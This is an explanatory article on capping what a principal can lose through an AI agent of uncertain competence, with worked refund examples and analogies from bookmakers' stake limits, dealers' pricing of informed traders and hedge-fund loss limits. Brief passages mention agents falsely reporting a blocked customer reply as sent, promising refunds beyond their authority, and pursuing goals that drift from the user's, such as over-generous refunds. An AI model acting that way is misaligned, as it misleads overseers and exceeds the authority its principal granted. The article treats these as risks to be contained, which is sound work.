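# Exposure caps and graduated limits for AI agents whose competence is uncertain

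## What is an exposure cap, and what uncertainty does it answer?

An exposure cap is a limit on how much a person or organisation can lose through someone whose skill, knowledge or motives are uncertain. Bookmakers cap the bets they accept, and banks cap what they lend to any one borrower. Companies that hand work to AI systems have begun to set similar limits through budgets, permissions and approval thresholds.

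Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to 50 dollars each without human approval. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, checks both against the refund policy and sends the money. It issues about 400 refunds a day. Some are wrong, and the retailer does not know how many.

Software for this is already on sale. AWS's announcement *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three additions to the same customer-service product line.

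Testing the agent first would reduce the retailer's uncertainty but leave a good deal of it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 language models followed a written policy when handling customer-service cases with simulated customers. Gemini 3.8 scored 94 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88, GPT-6 Astra 83 and MiniMax M3 only 23. A lost point doesn't necessarily mean a wrong refund, since an agent can also fail by refusing a customer who deserved one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of a customer-service test and found that models able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall and severe ones were rare.

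### The terms

The retailer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who bears the loss. The customer is the counterparty, the party on the other side of a bet, trade, loan or, in this case, refund. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or payments rather than only answering questions.

Exposure is the most that can be lost through one party's actions before someone can stop them. It differs from the loss the principal expects. A careful agent with access to the principal's whole bank account creates a large exposure even if it never makes a mistake. An exposure cap limits exposure, and it can be set in terms of money, number of actions, permissions or time.

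A graduated limit is a cap that rises or falls by a stated rule as evidence about the party accumulates. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes one for agents that take on paid contracts. It measures exposure as the total value of an agent's open contracts and ties the cap to the agent's weakest result across several robustness tests. The cap falls as the test results age, unless the agent passes new tests.

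Setting a cap is a separate decision from choosing a capable model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each step. The retailer can therefore buy the best model on the market and still give it a 50-dollar limit.

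### Ability, knowledge and motive

A principal may be unsure whether the other party can do the job, whether it knows something the principal does not, or whether it wants what the principal wants. Which of these uncertainties is a concern depends on the trade.

The danger to a bookmaker comes from customers who know something it doesn't. A bettor who has heard that the favourite is lame will back another horse at odds the bookmaker would never have offered had it heard the same news. The bookmaker has little reason to fear a customer's lack of ability, because it profits from people who judge horses badly. It also knows the customer's motive, since every bettor wants to take its money.

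A lender worries mostly about whether the borrower will have the money when the loan falls due and will choose to repay it. Borrowers know more than lenders about their own finances, but that knowledge matters to the lender only because it bears on whether they can and will repay.

The company that deploys an AI agent has all three worries at once. The test results above concern ability. The worry about knowledge arises because the agent has processed the whole conversation and every response from the company's systems, while the company may see one line in a log. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task based on this gap, in which the company's systems block a support bot's reply to a customer and the bot fails if it reports that the reply went out. The customer can also know things the agent doesn't. In another task in the benchmark, the customer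 has written in the support ticket that a member of staff already agreed to a full refund and a discount, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give that claim.

Motive is harder to observe. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can behave consistently, with well-calibrated confidence, and still pursue goals that differ from the user's. A mild mismatch can arise without any hidden plan. For example, if developers tune a support agent for customer satisfaction, generous refunds will raise its score. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) would therefore not let the team responsible for an agent's conversation quality be the sole owner of its spending ceiling.

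### Adverse selection

Private knowledge does more harm than an occasional bad deal because it affects who chooses to deal. In adverse selection, better-informed parties tend to deal only when the terms favour them, so the deals the less-informed party gets are worse than average.

Suppose a second-hand shop offers 100 dollars for any bicycle because that is the average value of a bicycle in town. People with a 200-dollar bicycle keep it, while people who have found a crack in the frame bring theirs in. Although the shop estimated the average correctly, it loses money because the bicycles it buys are worth less than that average.

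Bookmakers face the same problem with odds, and many limit a customer they suspect to a fraction of the normal maximum bet, known in the trade as a stake factor. The refund agent's error rate in a test is an average, like the value of the average bicycle in town. The simulated customers of Deng and colleagues differ in their needs and manner, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements. Real customers, however, can discover that the agent pays whenever someone claims that a parcel never arrived. Those who do will come back and may tell others, so an agent that errs on 5 per cent of ordinary complaints may err on most of the complaints from these customers.

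### The arithmetic of the worst case

The basic calculation needs no estimate of the agent's skill:

worst loss = loss per action × actions taken before someone notices the fault and stops it

The number of actions is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices the problem. If each refund is capped at 50 dollars, the agent issues 400 refunds a day, and nobody notices the problem for two days, the retailer can lose 50 × 400 × 2 = 40,000 dollars.

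That figure assumes that every refund is wrong and for the full amount. If 5 per cent were wrong, the loss over the same two days would be at most 2,000 dollars. The larger figure still matters because software errors tend to repeat. A clerk who misreads one order will probably read the next one correctly, but if a change in the order database makes every parcel look undelivered, the agent will pay every claim until someone intervenes.

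Each kind of limit works on a different part of the calculation:

| Limit | What it reduces | Change in the refund case | Worst loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | – | 50 dollars, 400 a day, 2 days | 40,000 |
| Lower ceiling per refund | Loss per action | 50 to 20 dollars | 16,000 |
| Limit on refunds per day | Rate of actions | 400 to 100 | 10,000 |
| Permission that lapses daily until someone checks the log | Delay | 2 days to 1 | 20,000 |
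| Total budget that only a person can refill | The product of all three | 5,000 dollars in all | 5,000 |

A total budget limits the loss even if the retailer gets the other three numbers wrong. But if the 5,000 dollars renew automatically each morning and nobody notices the fault for two days, the worst loss is 10,000 dollars.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation of refunds. With no restriction, the agent lost 302 dollars on average. A fixed cap on each refund reduced the loss only to 287 dollars and left the agent about 75 per cent of its full authority to act. A total budget reduced the loss to 147 dollars and left the agent slightly more authority, 77 per cent. The tightest budgets reduced the loss to 13 dollars but left the agent only a fifth of its authority. The amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions about fraud and penalties, but one would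 expect a total budget to reduce losses more, since a cap on single refunds doesn't limit their number.

The rate of 400 refunds a day describes an ordinary day. It is a limit only if the payment system refuses the 401st refund. Otherwise, the agent will exceed it when word spreads that it grants refunds. The rate also has to cover all the principal's agents together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, for an organisation willing to risk 250,000 dollars a day. When one price alert prompted them all to buy, every order passed its own check, but the organisation's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it would tolerate.

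In the same simulation, an emergency stop halted all the agents once recorded losses reached the limit. Exposure reached 1.03 times the limit when the stop registered losses instantly, and 2.2 times when it registered them fifty time steps late in a run of a thousand. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also count only the loss that remains after recovery, which is sensible where recovery is dependable. A retailer can cancel unspent store credit, but money refunded to a stranger's card is much harder to retrieve.

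Trading software often combines several of these limits. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), agents that trade on prediction markets have a cap on each trade (loss per action), a cap on the total they have at stake (the product) and a halt on new positions once losses pass a threshold (delay). Ordinary program code enforces all three, because earlier research had found risk guidance in the model's instructions unreliable. An instruction to stay under 50 dollars works only if the agent is competent enough to follow it, and that competence is uncertain.

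Even a limit enforced in code can miss part of the exposure. A payment system that blocks payments above 50 dollars does not stop the agent from promising a customer 500. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* also tests this, with a customer who demands a refund far above the agent's limit and an agent that fails if it promises the refund anyway. Such a promise may bind the company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which is what the business allowed it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what the business led customers to believe it could do. The customer sees only the official chat window, not the agent's limit. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A complete cap therefore has to cover what the agent tells customers as well as what it pays them.

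### What else a principal could do

A cap is one way to respond to a party whose competence is uncertain. The usual alternatives are to charge a higher price, inspect each action, demand collateral or refuse to deal.

Charging a higher price covers losses on average across many deals, but it doesn't limit the loss on any one deal, and it can make adverse selection worse. If the bicycle shop cuts its offer to 70 dollars, owners of sound 90-dollar bicycles won't sell, while owners of bicycles with cracked frames still will. With an AI agent, it is also unclear whom to charge. The retailer might negotiate a discount from the vendor or buy insurance, but the agent has no earnings to cover its mistakes.

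Inspection addresses the problem directly, since a competent reviewer stops the wrong refund before the money leaves. But reviewing 400 refunds a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, and the retailer bought the agent to save those hours. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) makes the same point about software, noting that if a human must read every line an agent writes, the agent can deliver no faster than people can read. Many deployments combine inspection with caps. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that an agent act alone up to a ceiling and pass anything larger to a human approver, with a second ceiling on the running total so that many small payments cannot add up to a large loss.

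Aldridge and Krawciw reject replacing the ceiling with the agent's own confidence as the way to decide which refunds a person should see. An agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it takes an ambiguous message as a request the customer never made. A confidence threshold may catch some errors, and the ceiling limits the loss from those it misses.

Collateral shifts the loss to the other party, who hands over something of value that the principal keeps if things go badly. It also gives that party a reason to behave well. An AI agent owns nothing it could pledge, so the vendor would have to provide any deposit and would then want to cap its own exposure.

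If the retailer refuses to use the agent, its exposure is zero, but it gives up the agent's work and honest customers wait longer for their money. The simulation in *Insuring Every Action* penalizes wrongly denied refunds as well as wrongly paid ones. The retailer also learns little about how the agent would have performed. It could let the agent draft refunds while staff approve and pay them, which produces a record at very little risk. But customers who know that a person makes the decision have less reason to try tricks that work on software, so the agent's results in its first weeks of paying refunds alone may differ from those in its months of drafting.

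## How do bookmakers limit customers who may know more than they do?

Bookmakers are open to adverse selection because they publish their odds and let customers choose which bets to make. Most large bookmakers respond with stake factors, which let them keep taking bets from a customer they suspect of being better informed but accept much less money on each one.

### How a stake factor works

A bookmaker sets a normal maximum bet for each market, meaning each question a customer can bet on. Each customer also has a stake factor, which starts at 1. Traders, the staff who set odds and watch the betting, can lower or raise it. The customer's limit in a market is the normal maximum multiplied by their stake factor, and the software refuses any bet above that limit.

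Suppose the normal maximum is 2,000 dollars on the winner of a football match and 200 dollars on the number of corners. A customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet 100 dollars on the winner and 10 dollars on the corners. At a factor of 0, the customer still has an account but can't bet.

The bookmaker's exposure also depends on the odds. Decimal odds give the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning bet costs the bookmaker the payout minus the stake. At odds of 3.00, a 2,000-dollar bet could cost it 4,000 dollars, while the limited customer's 100-dollar bet could cost it only 200.

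A stake factor doesn't limit the number of bets, just as the retailer's ceiling on single refunds doesn't limit the number of refunds. Someone restricted to 100 dollars a bet can still bet on forty matches in a weekend, or use a friend's account as well. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, Andrew Rhodes (2025), chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, lists betting through multiple accounts among the behaviours that restrictions may encourage.

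### Why closing line value shows skill sooner than profit

Odds can change between the time a bookmaker publishes them and the start of the event. Closing line value is how much better a bettor's odds were than the final odds. If a bettor backs a team at 2.10 and the odds at kick-off are 2.00, the closing line value is 2.10 ÷ 2.00 − 1, or 5 per cent. The bookmaker can calculate this at kick-off, before the result is known.

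Closing odds are a good benchmark because they reflect team news and the bets of well-informed people. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, compared the average closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 football games. The probabilities implied by the odds matched the actual frequency of wins and draws almost perfectly, apart from a consistent gap of 3 to 6 percentage points that the researchers attributed to the bookmakers' commission.

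Profit is a much noisier measure. Suppose two customers each make 100 bets of 100 dollars on outcomes with a true chance of 50 per cent. The skilled customer gets odds of 2.10 and makes an average of 5 dollars a bet. The ordinary customer gets odds of 1.91, which include the bookmaker's margin, and loses an average of 4.50 dollars a bet. After 100 bets, the skilled customer has a 31 per cent chance of being behind and the ordinary customer has a 31 per cent chance of being ahead, so a bookmaker that looked only at winnings would often confuse the two.

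The two customers' closing line values differ starting with the first bet. Against fair closing odds of 2.00, one customer is at plus 5 per cent and the other at minus 4.5. Real closing line values vary more than this, since odds also drift for reasons no bettor foresaw, but they vary far less than results, where winning and losing a 100-dollar bet differ by about 200 dollars. Closing line value is therefore a leading indicator, meaning a measure that is available often and quickly and predicts rare or slow outcomes.

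Beating the closing odds can be a misleading sign of skill. A bettor who beats them by less than the bookmaker's margin will still lose money in the long run. In an obscure market with little betting, the closing odds may be no more accurate than the opening ones. And if the bookmaker cuts its odds in response to a customer's bet, that customer will beat the closing odds partly because of their own bet.

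Bookmakers limit customers who keep beating the line, even if those customers have lost money overall. In SkayNews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors*, the professional bettor Rob Pizzola describes people who were thousands of dollars down when bookmakers limited them for this reason.

### What the regulators' data show

To test how closely stake factors and closing line value are related, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked the state's licensed bookmakers for both figures for every customer whose stake factor was above or below normal. Its staff reported in *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a reduced factor, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, who get personal hosts and incentives from bookmakers.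 Very few customers with reduced limits were VIPs.

On average, the bookmakers were limiting 0.64 per cent of accounts in December 2024. Few of these limits were mild. Of the limited accounts, 12.7 per cent could bet less than 1 per cent of the normal maximum, 57.6 per cent could bet 1 to 24 per cent of it, 11.9 per cent could bet 25 to 49 per cent, 14.3 per cent could bet 50 to 74 per cent, and 3.4 per cent could bet 75 per cent or more.

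When the regulator asked about the same accounts again in June 2025, most customers' stake factors had not changed in six months, even where their closing line value had changed substantially. A graduated limit is supposed to change with such evidence.

Bookmakers may not look at an account again once they have limited it. The commission's staff suggested making them review every limited customer by hand every six months. But a limited customer's later bets may also be poor evidence of what they know. Someone who can stake only 5 dollars has little reason to hunt for good odds, so their closing line value may fall even though they know as much as before. A bookmaker that restored the old limit because of that fall would be making a mistake.

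Rhodes reports on a much larger market, Britain, where some of the largest online bookmakers restricted 643,779 of their 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31 per cent, for commercial reasons in 2024. Of the restricted accounts, 62.17 per cent had a reduced stake factor and 51.69 per cent had been closed. The overlap suggests that many customers first had their stakes cut and then lost their accounts. Bookmakers had also stopped 19.15 per cent of restricted accounts from betting without formally closing them. Only 5.72 per cent were restricted just in particular markets, such as horse racing, although a bettor's special knowledge is often that narrow.

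| | Massachusetts, December 2024 | Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a reduced stake factor | 0.64% | 2.68% |
| Of these, held below half the normal maximum | 82.2% | 88.1% |
| Of these, held to about 1% of the maximum or less | 12.7% | 22.4% |

The British severity bands add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, so small differences between the columns mean little. The gap in the first row may be partly because Massachusetts asked for data on all registered customers, some of whom had presumably stopped betting, while Britain counted only active accounts.

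Neither figure gives the share of people affected, because one person may have accounts with several bookmakers. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* presents the British figure alongside the newspaper's own survey, in which 31.8 per cent of respondents said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the last year. Readers who answer a racing paper's survey on betting are probably keener and better informed than the average customer.

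### How many limited customers were harmless?

In the British data, 46.78 per cent of restricted customers were in profit over the life of their accounts, compared with 25.42 per cent of all active customers. If those percentages hold across the whole sample, bookmakers restricted only about 8 per cent of the accounts in profit, but that was more than twice the rate for accounts in loss, which was about 3 per cent.

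The data also show that 51.29 per cent of restricted customers had lost money. These losses don't establish that the restrictions were wrong, because a skilled bettor can easily be behind for a long time, as the example of the 100 bets showed. Bookmakers also restrict people for arbitrage, which means backing both sides of an event with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit overall. An arbitrage bettor loses one of each pair of bets, and may well lose more often with one bookmaker than with another. A profit doesn't show that a restriction was right either, since a quarter of all customers were in profit and many of them must have been lucky.

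Bookmakers sometimes limit customers by mistake. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024) record a representative of the bookmaker Fanatics acknowledging errors in restricting accounts, and BetMGM saying it had resolved the cases of casual bettors caught by its analysis. SkayNews quotes Chris Fargis, who used to run the DraftKings sportsbook, as saying that bookmakers limit too many accounts, and too harshly.

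Some of this error would remain even if bookmakers knew each customer's exact chance of being skilled. Pizzola's impression is that many bookmakers would turn away a customer with a 75 per cent chance of winning in the long run. In the example above, a skilled customer costs the bookmaker 5 dollars per bet and an ordinary one earns it 4.50. A customer with a 75 per cent chance of being skilled therefore costs it about 2.60 dollars per bet on average. The bookmaker loses less money by limiting all such customers, even though a quarter of them are not skilled.

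To measure how often it limits the wrong customers, a bookmaker would have to leave some of the customers it suspects unlimited and see how they did. Letting them bet small stakes provides some of the same information. FanDuel told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that it still learns from the bets of limited customers. Closing an account or setting its stake factor to 0 ends the betting record and removes most of the chance of discovering a mistake.

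### An experiment with 265 bets

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner bet their own money and found out how quickly bookmakers impose limits. They looked for a bookmaker whose odds were out of line with everyone else's, rather than trying to predict football better than the bookmakers.

Their program averaged the odds for each possible result across bookmakers and turned the average into a probability. It then subtracted 5 percentage points, mainly to allow for the bookmakers' margin, and recommended a bet if any bookmaker offered odds higher than the fair odds for the reduced probability. For example, average odds of 2.00 imply a probability of 50 per cent. Subtracting 5 points leaves 45 per cent, for which fair odds are 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.22. If a bookmaker offered 2.30, the program would recommend the bet.

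They tested the method on past odds, then for six weeks with imaginary bets placed at odds they had checked on the bookmakers' sites, and finally with real money:

| Stage | Bets | Return reported |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Odds one to five hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Imaginary bets, March–April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, April–September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

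The real bets made a profit of 957.50 dollars. If all 265 stakes were 50 dollars, that is a return of 7.2 per cent, so the reported 8.5 per cent is right only if some stakes were smaller.

Bookmakers began to limit the accounts of Kaunitz and colleagues after the group had been betting for a few weeks, according to one passage in their paper, or a few months, according to another. The bookmakers held some bets for manual inspection, then refused most of them or offered to take less than 50 dollars. One offered to accept 11.11 dollars, another 10.45 and a third 1.25. The researchers gave up, partly because they could no longer choose their bets freely and the bets still accepted were unlikely to be a random selection.

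Their profit was not yet strong evidence of skill. They compared all 672 bets, real and imaginary, with a simulation that picked games and results at random. The simulation did at least as well about one time in eleven (p = 0.089), too often to meet the usual threshold of one in twenty. Each bookmaker had even less evidence, because it saw only its own share of the 265 real bets.

The bookmakers are therefore unlikely to have acted on the researchers' winnings alone. They didn't disclose their reasons, but the pattern was visible from the start because every bet took odds that were unusually high for the market. The researchers also knew very little that the bookmakers didn't, since anyone could look up other bookmakers' odds. The bookmakers could have corrected their own odds instead of limiting the researchers.

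### Bookmakers that welcome skilled bettors

Some bookmakers let skilled customers bet and use their bets to correct the odds. Circa Las Vegas' *How Lines Are Set* describes this process at a bookmaker that publishes the first line of the week for college football. A line is the bookmaker's current price, often a points handicap. Betting limits are usually lower when the opening line appears. Professionals bet against the line where they think it is wrong, and the bookmaker moves it until the professionals either disagree with one another or stop betting.

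Suppose the bookmaker opens Alabama as 3-point favourites over LSU, so that a bet on Alabama wins only if Alabama wins by more than 3 points. It accepts at most 2,000 dollars per bet. Professionals back Alabama, and the bookmaker moves the line to 4 points. They back Alabama again, and the bookmaker moves it to 5. Now some of them back LSU and the rest lose interest. The bookmaker has taken a few small bets at poor prices, and in return it has a line that well-informed bettors no longer want to bet against. It can now raise the maximum bet to 20,000 dollars at much less risk.

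Unlike a stake factor, a low opening limit of this kind addresses the bookmaker's uncertainty about its own price, so it applies equally to every customer in that market. The bookmaker raises the limit as betting tests the price, without first requiring customers to prove harmless. It still often ignores a large bet from a recreational player, which provides little information about the right line, but may move the line after a professional's bet. Dealers in financial markets adjust their quotes for similar reasons.

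Prime Sports works similarly. Joe Brennan, its executive chairman, told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that every customer can bet the maximum posted for a market, although the price may change after a skilled customer has bet. In CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, he gives the example of Patriot League college basketball, where Prime can learn from a specialist's early bet that its line is too generous, and he regards such customers as working for the company, in a way.

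The large recreational bookmakers can get this information without paying for it. Establish The Run, a site for bettors, argues that firms such as DraftKings and BetMGM copy the lines of bookmakers like Circa, which accepted losses to skilled bettors in order to improve those lines. If the large firms also took those bettors' bets, they would be paying for information that is already public. This works only while other bookmakers are willing to take the bets.

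Limits also let a bookmaker offer more things to bet on. The day before a round of basketball play-offs, the same writer could bet at DraftKings on how many steals a particular bench player would make, while Circa offered only the handicap, the winner and the total score. A bookmaker can't price thousands of minor bets carefully, so someone who has studied one of them may spot a bad price. DraftKings can accept that risk because it can cut the stakes of anyone who exploits its bad prices. The writer, who wins money in small markets, adds that without limits those markets would attract professional firms and most of today's winners would lose their advantage.

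Bookmakers have another commercial reason to keep skilled bettors out. The economist Steven Levitt argued in *Why Are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?* (2004) that bookmakers predict results better than most of their customers and set prices that exploit the customers' biases, rather than simply trying to balance the money on each side of a bet. If the public is too fond of favourites, for instance, a bookmaker can offer poor odds on the favourite. This makes the odds on the underdog more attractive than they would otherwise be, which costs the bookmaker little as long as few people betting large sums notice.

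### The bettors' complaint and the operators' reply

Bettors object that bookmakers invite everyone to win and then stop the people who do. One customer quoted by New England Public Media (2024) says some betting sites limit him to 5 dollars at a time, although all he did was study sport and build models. At the 2024 meeting in Massachusetts, the bettors' representative Richard Schuetz compared bookmakers to an art auction that bans anyone who knows about art. Other speakers complained that customers receive VIP treatment for losing heavily. The regulator worried that restricted bettors would turn to illegal bookmakers, which pay no state tax and protect customers less.

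The operators replied that they restrict only a small minority of customers, which lets them offer everyone else better prices and higher limits. They also denied limiting people merely for winning. BetMGM said it looks at betting patterns as well as results, and Caesars said a big win after a run of losses would not concern it. The regulator's later data are consistent with this, since a person can beat the closing line without winning. But bookmakers care whether a customer beats the line because it predicts that the customer will win.

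The law generally lets bookmakers decide whether to limit a customer. Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission signals intent to regulate sports wagering limits* notes that operators reserve the right in their customer contracts to set limits. Rhodes points out that British bookmakers may refuse business as long as they don't discriminate on protected grounds, which don't include skill at betting.

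A regulator could instead require bookmakers to accept bets up to some minimum size from everyone. FanDuel said that operators' revenue fell sharply where Australia and Spain tried this. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, doubted that the Australian approach would solve the problem. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025), he expected operators to respond in ways that might make betting worse for recreational customers. In his presentation he preferred exchanges, where bettors trade with one another and the operator has less reason to care who wins.

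Since 1 June 2026, Massachusetts has required bookmakers to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, stating the markets affected and the specific reason. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) explains that every further cut requires a new notice, and that customers limited before the rule began must receive one too. Commissioners said in advance that "due to a business decision" would not count as a reason.

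The first notices were only slightly more informative. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* describes one from DraftKings that cited activity suggesting the customer was targeting a "perceived market inefficiency". Fanatics told several customers that their behaviour matched that of a network of restricted users. Neither explanation identifies the bets that led to the restrictions. The operators have a reason to be vague, because detailed explanations would help customers evade the controls, as DraftKings had argued in 2024. But a customer the bookmaker has misjudged needs those details to contest the decision.

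Some bookmakers may have closed customers' accounts instead of giving them an explanation. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that operators closed some accounts around the time the rule took effect. The rule, reproduced in Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, requires notice when a bookmaker has limited a patron's betting but doesn't mention closure. It may have given bookmakers a reason to close accounts rather than limit them, but the British figures show that bookmakers were already closing accounts on a large scale in Britain.

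Enforcement has begun with a memo in which the Massachusetts regulator's staff allege that Fanatics sent no notice to 132 customers it limited between 29 July and 7 September 2026 (*Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*, 2026). The papers for the commission's November meeting included no announcement of a penalty.

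## How do trading desks limit informed counterparties and their own traders?

Dealers in shares and bonds quote one price at which they will sell and a lower one at which they will buy. Like bookmakers, they have some customers who know more than they do. Trading firms must also limit their own traders, who can lose the firm's money through poor judgement, bad luck or faulty software.

### How dealers price the risk of informed customers

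Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out the prices a dealer must quote to break even when some customers are better informed. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 110 or 90 dollars, so its average value is 100. A share m of customers know the true value, and they buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. The dealer can't tell the two groups apart, so it quotes everyone the same prices.

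If the dealer sells at a price A, it loses 110 − A to each informed buyer and makes an average of A − 100 from each uninformed one. On average, half of each group buys. The dealer therefore breaks even when

m × (110 − A) = (1 − m) × (A − 100)

which gives A = 100 + 10m. By the same reasoning, it should buy at 100 − 10m. If a fifth of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 102 and buys at 98. Out of 100 customers, an average of 10 informed buyers then cost it 8 dollars each, and 40 uninformed buyers pay it 2 dollars each above the average value. Both amounts come to 80 dollars.

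The dealer also learns from each trade. After one customer buys at 102, the chance that the asset is worth 110 rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the dealer raises its selling price to 103.85 and its buying price to 100. A second purchase raises the chance to 69 per cent. Circa's opening line moves for the same reason when professionals keep backing one team.

A larger share of informed customers widens the spread, the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices, but also helps the dealer learn faster. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, doubling that share from 10 to 20 per cent roughly doubles the spread, and prices come to reflect nearly all the private information in about a quarter of the time. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) extended the model to an asset whose value keeps changing and found that the two effects cancel out in the long run. A narrow spread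 is therefore poor evidence that a dealer's customers know little.

Sometimes a dealer can't find a price that uninformed customers will accept and that also covers its losses to informed ones. Suppose uninformed customers refuse to pay more than 103 dollars. Once more than 30 per cent of customers are informed, the break-even price is above 103, the uninformed buyers leave, and the dealer loses money at any selling price below 110. Glosten and Milgrom show that the same thing can happen when uninformed customers drop out gradually as the price rises. The market then stays closed, because the dealer has no trades to learn from. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. A low limit on quantity makes those early losses affordable.

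### Why a large order is a warning

Customers in Glosten and Milgrom's model trade one unit at a time. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) lets them choose between a small order and a large one. An informed trader who expects to make $8 a share would rather buy 1,000 shares than 100. The size of an uninformed trader's order depends instead on how much they need to invest or withdraw. A large order is therefore more likely than a small one to come from someone with private information.

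Suppose a fifth of customers are informed, as before, and half of the uninformed customers want to trade 100 shares while the other half want to trade 1,000. If informed traders place only large orders, they account for a third of the large purchases and none of the small ones. The dealer then breaks even by charging 103.33 dollars a share on large orders and 100 dollars a share on small ones. An informed buyer who knows the asset is worth 110 dollars a share makes about 6,670 dollars on the large order and 1,000 dollars on the small one, so they choose the large order despite its worse price.

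With these numbers, informed traders place only large orders if those are at least one and a half times the size of small ones. Below that ratio, some of them switch to small orders, and the dealer has to charge more for small orders too, though large orders still get the worse price.

Easley and O'Hara assume that each informed trader ignores how a trade will affect later opportunities. In practice, an informed buyer might split a purchase of 1,000 shares into ten orders of 100 to get a better price. The dealer therefore has to update its prices after each order and watch the running total.

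The dealer also has reasons to limit quantity rather than rely on price alone. One is that the break-even price depends on the dealer's estimate of how many customers are informed, which may be wrong. If it sells at 102 dollars because it believes a fifth are informed, but half are, the break-even price is actually 105 and it loses an average of 3 dollars a share. It would lose 300 dollars on an order for 100 shares and 300,000 dollars on an order for 100,000.

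Even a dealer with a correct estimate can go bankrupt before its gains and losses average out. Glosten and Milgrom exclude this risk from their model by giving the dealer unlimited cash and shares. They note that quotes on the New York Stock Exchange at the time were valid only for a stated number of shares, typically 100. After selling that many, the dealer could change the price before selling more.

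### Limits on the firm's own traders

A trading firm's own traders buy and sell with its money, and the firm bears the losses. It can't protect itself from them by quoting a worse price, as it can with an outside customer. A trader is therefore more like the AI agent that issues refunds with a retailer's money than an outside customer is. The firm is unsure how skilled the trader is, and a bonus can also encourage too much risk, because the trader shares in large profits but doesn't repay large losses.

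Firms use position limits, which cap how much a trader can hold, and loss limits, which restrict or stop their trading after they lose a set amount. A loss limit alone doesn't cap exposure. Suppose a trader holds 100 million dollars of shares and has a loss limit of 5 million. If the price falls slowly, the firm can sell once the shares are down 5 per cent. If the price falls 12 per cent overnight, the firm loses 12 million before it can act. A position limit of 40 million would have kept that loss to 4.8 million.

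Multi-manager hedge funds divide their investors' money among many separate trading teams, and cut back or close teams that lose too much. eFinancialCareers, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Millennium, one of the largest of these funds, takes back half the capital of a manager who runs 1 billion dollars after a loss of 50 million, or 5 per cent. After a loss of 75 million, the manager will probably lose their job.

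After the first cut, a manager who keeps the same mix of bets at half the size loses half as much on a bad day. This gives the fund more time, before losses reach 75 million, to see whether they will continue. The cut also limits the damage from a manager who expects to be fired and decides to gamble. But recovery becomes harder, because the manager must now earn 10 per cent on the remaining 500 million to make back the 50 million. The manager may also go without a bonus until then. The trader Brent Donnelly, cited by eFinancialCareers, has pointed out that a bank trader who loses 10 million dollars starts the next year afresh, while a hedge fund trader must first make the money back.

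A 5 per cent loss is weak evidence that a manager lacks skill. Suppose two managers' annual returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One manager has no skill and averages zero, while the other averages 3 per cent. The unskilled manager has about a 32 per cent chance of being down 5 per cent at some point in the first year, and the skilled manager has about a 16 per cent chance. Many skilled managers will therefore hit the limit. A fund may accept this because it can hire replacements and waiting for better evidence could cost far more than 50 million dollars. According to eFinancialCareers, 15 to 20 per cent of people leave Millennium each year, typically after a loss of more than 7.5 per cent.

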